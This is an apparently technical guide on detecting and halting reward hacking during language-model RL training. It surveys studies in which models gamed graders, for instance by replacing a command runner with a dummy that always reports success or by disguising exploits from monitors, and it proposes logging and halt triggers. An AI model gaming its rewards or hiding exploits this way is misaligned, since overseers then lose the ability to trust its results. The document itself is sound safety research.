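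Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 had started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the model's fine-tuning data, and suspects a loop in which one model's rewarded outputs become training data that makes the habit more common. No benchmark collapsed, so an alarm based only on falling quality would not have gone off.

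### Production environments and an open reproduction

Anthropic has also studied exploitation in coding environments from its own production training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. Models that learned the exploits also behaved badly on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work. The design is better suited to studying the consequences of exploitation than its timing. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the exploits without such help, so we can't use when exploitation began in these runs to estimate how long an uninformed model would take.

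Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced the experiment with open models on programming-contest problems that had three known loopholes. They fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, then trained each with two seeds and no hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) learned to exploit the reward, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) did. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tested. One 32-billion-parameter run learned to exploit the reward and later stopped, so anyone who checked only the final checkpoint would have missed it.

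Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, got a different result with the larger GPT-OSS model. They gave it no documents or hints, but trained it on a more varied set of coding environments and arranged the tasks to encourage exploration. The model found many exploits. In one environment designed to have no universal shortcut, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

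The same model therefore looked resistant in one set of environments and exploited another. The two studies also differed in their training settings, so variety may not be the only cause. Even so, a tester who had seen only the runs by Golechha and colleagues could easily have wrongly concluded that the model would be resistant elsewhere.

### What changes with scale

More capable policies can find loopholes that earlier ones missed. In its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Before its main run, Xiaomi had an AI agent search the prepared environments for exploits, repaired what the agent found, and repeated the search. The agent found many exploits that had not appeared in earlier training, and later rounds kept exposing more. Xiaomi stopped only when the agent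 could no longer find a successful exploit, and still audited rollouts during training in case the policy found others.

Realistic environments also contain loopholes that a small test with one prompt and one program can't reveal. When Xiaomi's model had to repair a bug in an open-source library, it sometimes installed a newer version of the library and copied the fix. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched a project's version history for the reference solution. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a model trained to make slides learned to keep calling a review tool that always reported success.

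The number of environments also matters. If 5% of them have an exploitable flaw, ten random environments have a 40% chance of including at least one, while a production mix of 200 would contain about ten. In a large mix, however, averaging can hide a single exploit. If a loophole exists in only 1% of prompts, a policy that uses it every time has an overall exploit rate of 1%, far below the thresholds that most studies use for onset.

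Xiaomi reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout its final run. But 2% of a step is about 500 rollouts, enough to include every rollout for 31 prompts. Rates for each environment would show whether the exploits were scattered or concentrated. The 2% figure also excludes any exploits that neither the grader nor the auditors confirmed.

Developers also revise rewards during a run. Anthropic and Xiaomi both repaired environments, and *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that examines rollouts for exploits and uses the findings to refine the rewards. The steps before a revision don't show whether the model will exploit the new reward, so a reward introduced at step 9,600 of a 10,000-step run is tested for only 400 steps.

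However, the policy does not return to its starting behaviour. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy can relearn an old exploit much faster than it first learned it. A revised reward may therefore fail much sooner than a test starting from a fresh policy would suggest.

### Evidence that larger runs are not always worse

Larger models don't always start exploiting rewards sooner. Some studies found that gold scores peaked at similar distances in policies of different sizes, and Deng and colleagues used runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict onset in a 4-billion-parameter one. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained Kimi K2.5, a much larger model than GPT-OSS 120B. Kimi exploited its rewards less often at the start and never found the exploit that GPT-OSS used in a set of bug-fixing tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, so its size may have had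 little to do with these results.

Learning curves can also extrapolate well. Khatri and colleagues modelled the pass rate R as a function of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

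The formula also shows why a method that wins a short test can lose a long one. Suppose two methods start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 5,000:

| Compute | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 35% | 31% |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | 49% | 56% |

Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals among real training methods. But their accurate predictions give only limited reassurance about exploitation. Their fitted curve can level off but never fall, so it can't represent overoptimization. They fitted it to results on held-out problems from the training dataset, which test whether the skill generalizes but may share flaws with the training reward. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose, which is better evidence that the gains were real.

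On this evidence, a test result carries over best when the full run trains on the same rewards and environments for a similar distance, even if the policy is somewhat larger. It carries over poorly when the full run adds tools, tasks or rewards missing from the test.

### What to log and when to score

No practical test covers everything in a production run, so the tester should treat the full run as a continuation of the test. At every step, the tester should log the proxy reward, exploit rate and reward version for each environment. The log should also include the distance from the initial policy, the number of rollouts since training began, and the number since each reward last changed.

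Detectors for known exploits can run on the training rollouts, as described earlier. To look for unknown ones, the tester can automate the comparison that exposed the goblins. When a word or action is becoming more common, software can check whether rollouts that contain it get higher rewards than rollouts for the same prompt that don't. This would flag a habit while it was still rare and apparently harmless. Some flagged habits will be improvements, so a person or a separate model has to read examples.

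Gold scores take more work to collect. Khatri and colleagues scored 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts every 100 steps. Over 7,400 steps, that is about 1.2 million responses, a fifth as many as the training itself would have used. The tester can score fewer by taking a large sample only at step numbers that are each 1.5 times the last, with small samples in between. If the reward changes, the tester should return to short intervals. With batches as large as Xiaomi's, the whole run may take only dozens of steps, so the tester should score every step.

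At least one detector should have no influence on the reward. Xiaomi's grader sets the reward of a confirmed exploit to zero, which removes the incentive for exploits it recognizes, but it still rewards any it misses. Deng and colleagues warn that such interventions can teach a policy to disguise its exploits. If the exploit rate measured by the training grader then falls, the policy may be exploiting less or hiding it better, and only a separate detector could help distinguish the two. Searching the model's written reasoning is not enough, because Golechha and colleagues found runs in which the model reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted an exploit.

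### When to halt

The developer should agree on the triggers before the run starts, when stopping costs nothing. The following are reasonable starting points:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A confirmed attempt to alter the scoring code or leave the sandbox | Suspend that environment immediately |
| A detector flags over 5% of one environment's rollouts at two evaluations in a row | Suspend the environment and rescore earlier checkpoints to date the onset |
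| The gold score falls by more than the noise while the proxy rises | Pause the whole run |
| An exploit appears on tasks where it earns no reward | Pause the whole run and return to an earlier checkpoint |

Requiring two evaluations in a row prevents most false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2.2% of honest rollouts and the tester checks 100 rollouts from each of 200 environments. At each evaluation, about five environments will have more than 5% of their rollouts flagged by chance. If the errors are random, some environment will exceed 5% twice in a row only about once in nine evaluations.

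The last trigger covers the behavior Anthropic saw when its model addressed nonexistent reviewers. Suspending one environment won't remove an exploit that has spread beyond the tasks that reward it. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments known to be exploitable. In simulations of other tasks, that model was willing to tamper with its own reward and attack outside systems.

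Returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than training the exploit away, since a policy can relearn an exploit quickly. The checkpoint should come from before the exploit began to spread, which may be well before the alarm. In the earlier example, where the exploit doubled every ten steps, an alarm at 50% of rollouts would require going back about 90 steps. An exploit that spreads more slowly requires an older checkpoint. Anthropic went back three days, which would be about 3,800 steps at the pace of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 198-hour training run.

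A suspended environment should stay out of training until someone other than its owner has checked the repair. A second reviewer should also have to approve dismissing an alarm, given how often Anthropic's reviewers let flawed environments continue.

### How to treat a change of reward or data

Before using a changed reward in the run, the tester should confirm that it scores saved examples of known exploits below honest responses. An agent should then search the changed reward for other loopholes, as Xiaomi's agent did.

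The tester should also score the current checkpoint with both versions of the reward and keep using the old version for evaluation, so that a change in the reward's scale isn't mistaken for a change in the policy.

An early improvement after a change is weak evidence that it worked. Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt partway through training that strongly forbade exploitation, but left the loopholes in place. Reward and exploitation both dropped, then soon rose again. A tester who checked only during the dip would have reported success. Monitoring after a change should last at least as long as the original test took to reveal exploitation.

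New data needs the same treatment, because it can add loopholes or raise the rate of an existing exploit even if the reward stays the same. If the developer only removes a flawed environment, the clocks for the unchanged environments can keep running, but the tester should still watch those environments for the exploit that the policy learned in the removed one.

Before developers fine-tune a new model on an old one's outputs, they should also search those outputs for every exploit and unexplained habit in the log. Otherwise the new model starts training with the exploit already learned, as GPT-5.5 did with its goblins, and a waiting time measured on a model without the exploit no longer applies.
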